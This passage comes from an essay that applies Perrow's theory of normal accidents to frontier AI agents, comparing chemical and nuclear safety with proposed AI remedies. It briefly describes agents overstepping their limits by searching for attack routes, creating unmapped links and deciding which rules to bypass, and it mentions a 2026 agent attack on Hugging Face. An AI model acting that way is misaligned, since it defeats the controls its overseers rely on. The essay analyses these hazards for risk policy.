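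| A poor emergency response | Nobody able to stop the agents and cancel their logins quickly |

The comparison is weakest for the wind, because an agent can search for a route, while the wind blows regardless of where people live. Suppose a dangerous release becomes a catastrophe only if four other conditions hold, and each holds by chance one time in four, independently of the rest. Then one release in 256 becomes a catastrophe. If agents keep searching until they find both a route and an exposed organization, two of the conditions are almost always met, and the figure rises to about one in 16. Perrow's reassurance depends on the conditions coinciding only by chance, so it applies less to a system that can look for them.

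Distance also protects people less from a harmful program than from a gas leak, because gas thins out as it spreads, while a program works as well on the thousandth computer as on the first. But a software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, and a chemical company has no equivalent.

Several of these conditions held in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the damage was small, probably in large part because the agents were mainly looking for information about a test. Nobody has counted AI incidents in a way comparable to the count of 17 chemical releases, and doing so would first require agreement on which incidents had catastrophic potential.

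### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

An article summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the strongest version of the policy conclusion, that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no human effort can make them safe. Perrow's book is more selective. It places technologies on a second chart by their net catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. Catastrophic potential here includes component failure accidents as well as system accidents, because either can do the same harm to a town downwind.

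Perrow wanted society to abandon technologies that could cause a catastrophe and had cheap alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would restrict those that were somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, including some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, because their risks were low, their alternatives were expensive, or both. These included mining, air traffic control, highways and chemical plants.

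Perrow put chemical plants in the same corner as nuclear plants on his chart of complexity and coupling, but in the mildest of his three policy groups. He expected a chemical accident to kill hundreds of people at most, and a modern economy cannot easily do without chemicals. According to Ohio University, he also regarded petrochemical companies as mature, mostly well run and strongly motivated to avoid accidents, while nuclear companies knew they could pass most of the cost on to their customers. He thought the technologies in the mildest group were partly self-correcting and that modest efforts could improve them.

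Bhopal undermined the first of these reasons. It also exposed a problem with putting a whole industry in one group, because the cost of alternatives varies by process. DuPont took about a year to find a way to make methomyl without a large stock of MIC. By Perrow's criteria, a large MIC tank near a town should be restricted or abandoned, even though the chemical industry as a whole should not.

The scheme also includes value judgments. Perrow discusses a survey in which experts and members of the public rated 30 activities. The two groups largely agreed on which were dreaded, familiar or potentially catastrophic, but not on which were riskiest. The experts seemed to judge risk by the number of deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and the effect on future generations. Perrow thought the public's concerns were reasonable. By his reasoning, 50 deaths in a town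 of 100 people are worse than 50 deaths scattered across a state's roads, because they also destroy a community. Someone who counts only deaths would reject that, and would probably put nuclear power in a milder group.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow offers more gradual measures: run smaller operations, decouple them, move them away from cities, and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Making companies pay relies partly on insurers, who have traditionally promoted safety to avoid paying claims. But Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that earned more from exchanging its premiums between currencies than from insuring property safely. It cut its property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier customers. More fires and explosions followed, and the public bore much of the cost.

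Where frontier AI falls in this scheme depends on how it is used. An agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check does little harm when it fails, so Perrow would presumably tolerate it. Testing whether a model will hack with its safety filters removed is more dangerous, but a developer that gives up such tests may release a model without knowing what it can do, so they look like a case for restriction. Experts disagree so much about the catastrophic potential of AI as a whole that its place on the chart would depend mostly on which experts one believes.

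### Remedies proposed for AI

Researchers and companies have proposed making AI accidents rarer or less harmful by slowing agents down and limiting their autonomy, connecting them to fewer systems, copying high reliability organizations, having outsiders investigate accidents, and preparing society to absorb the harm.

Slowing agents down, or requiring a person to approve their actions, makes sense if coupling depends mainly on how people use a system, as Maas's example of the courts suggests. But this slack costs money. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Canada's nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and Leveson and colleagues say the same of loosely coupled designs in general. A developer that slows its agents may lose customers to one that does not, even if both know that slower is safer. A regulator could largely remove this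 disadvantage, at least within one country, by imposing the same delay on everyone. Delay would still be a problem for uses such as network defence, where a slow response is itself dangerous.

Connecting agents to fewer systems assumes that complexity comes more from the links between parts than from the opaque model inside. Some links are easy to give up. Perrow notes that engineering doesn't require putting storage pools for spent fuel on top of nuclear reactors, where a loss of power could set them off. OpenAI's shared package store was a similar convenience, and the company has since removed it from the environment where its agents run. Other links are the reason people want agents, since an assistant that can't reach a company's files can't do much work there. The more serious objection is that agents can create links that don't appear on anyone's diagram of the system.

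High reliability practices, which Dietterich recommended for high-risk uses of AI, assume that people can master complexity through training, vigilance and deference to those closest to the work. Perrow denied that such efforts could prevent normal accidents, and Dulac and colleagues argue more broadly that high reliability research has limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson and colleagues describe this research as holding that front-line workers know the technology best and may have to get round "foolish" rules in a crisis. When an AI agent does the front-line work, however, its developers cannot safely give it the same freedom, because an agent that decides which rules are foolish is one of the hazards they are trying to control. The habits of reporting small oddities and distrusting a clean record still seem worth copying, because they depend more on honesty and time than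 on complete knowledge.

Calls for independent investigation, such as METR's after the Hugging Face attack, are based on the idea that systems become less complex as experience reveals their hidden interactions. Aviation is the best precedent for this. But people may learn little from some accidents. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two US fighter jets that shot down two helicopters full of peacekeeping officials in clear weather, after more than 1,000 sorties. Many small mistakes had combined, and the hundreds of corrective steps that followed were largely irrelevant. An AI agent that looks for new routes to its goal makes it even harder to learn from past accidents.

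Investigators also need protection from the industry they examine. In 1975 the United States created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. But Perrow reports that the NRC sharply increased its inspections after several near misses, then cut them back when a senator who had received large donations from the industry threatened to halve the agency's budget. The investigators from METR and Redwood were less independent than the NRC, since they worked at OpenAI's invitation and under its conditions.

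Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, depends on AI systems being loosely coupled to the rest of society, so that a failure in one place causes few failures elsewhere. Chemical makers designed for loose coupling in the nineteenth century. At the DuPont gunpowder mills on the Brandywine river in Delaware, the builders put thick masonry on three sides and thin wood on the side facing the water. When the powder exploded, the blast went out over the river and spared the neighbouring buildings. Perrow points out that a modern chemical plant near a city is too large to protect this way.

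In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow was nevertheless hopeful about another kind of resilience. After the year 2000 passed without widespread computer failures, he suggested that societies may be more like webs than rigid grids, with many overlapping routes to the same goal. Operators and even customers can find these routes for themselves. If one payment system fails, for example, people can use another or pay in cash. This protection shrinks if essential institutions all rely on the same few AI models.

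Plans for recovery can also be fictional. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied official plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown and protecting waterways from huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents" because the planners had no experience of such events and extrapolated from minor ones. A plan for a large AI accident would have the same weakness, and its approval might encourage a company to take the risk. In a later book, Perrow recommended reducing "the size of the targets" so that a failure of any kind would do less harm. *Risky business*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of that book, doubts that even this is possible if executives have other priorities and governments do not regulate more vigorously.
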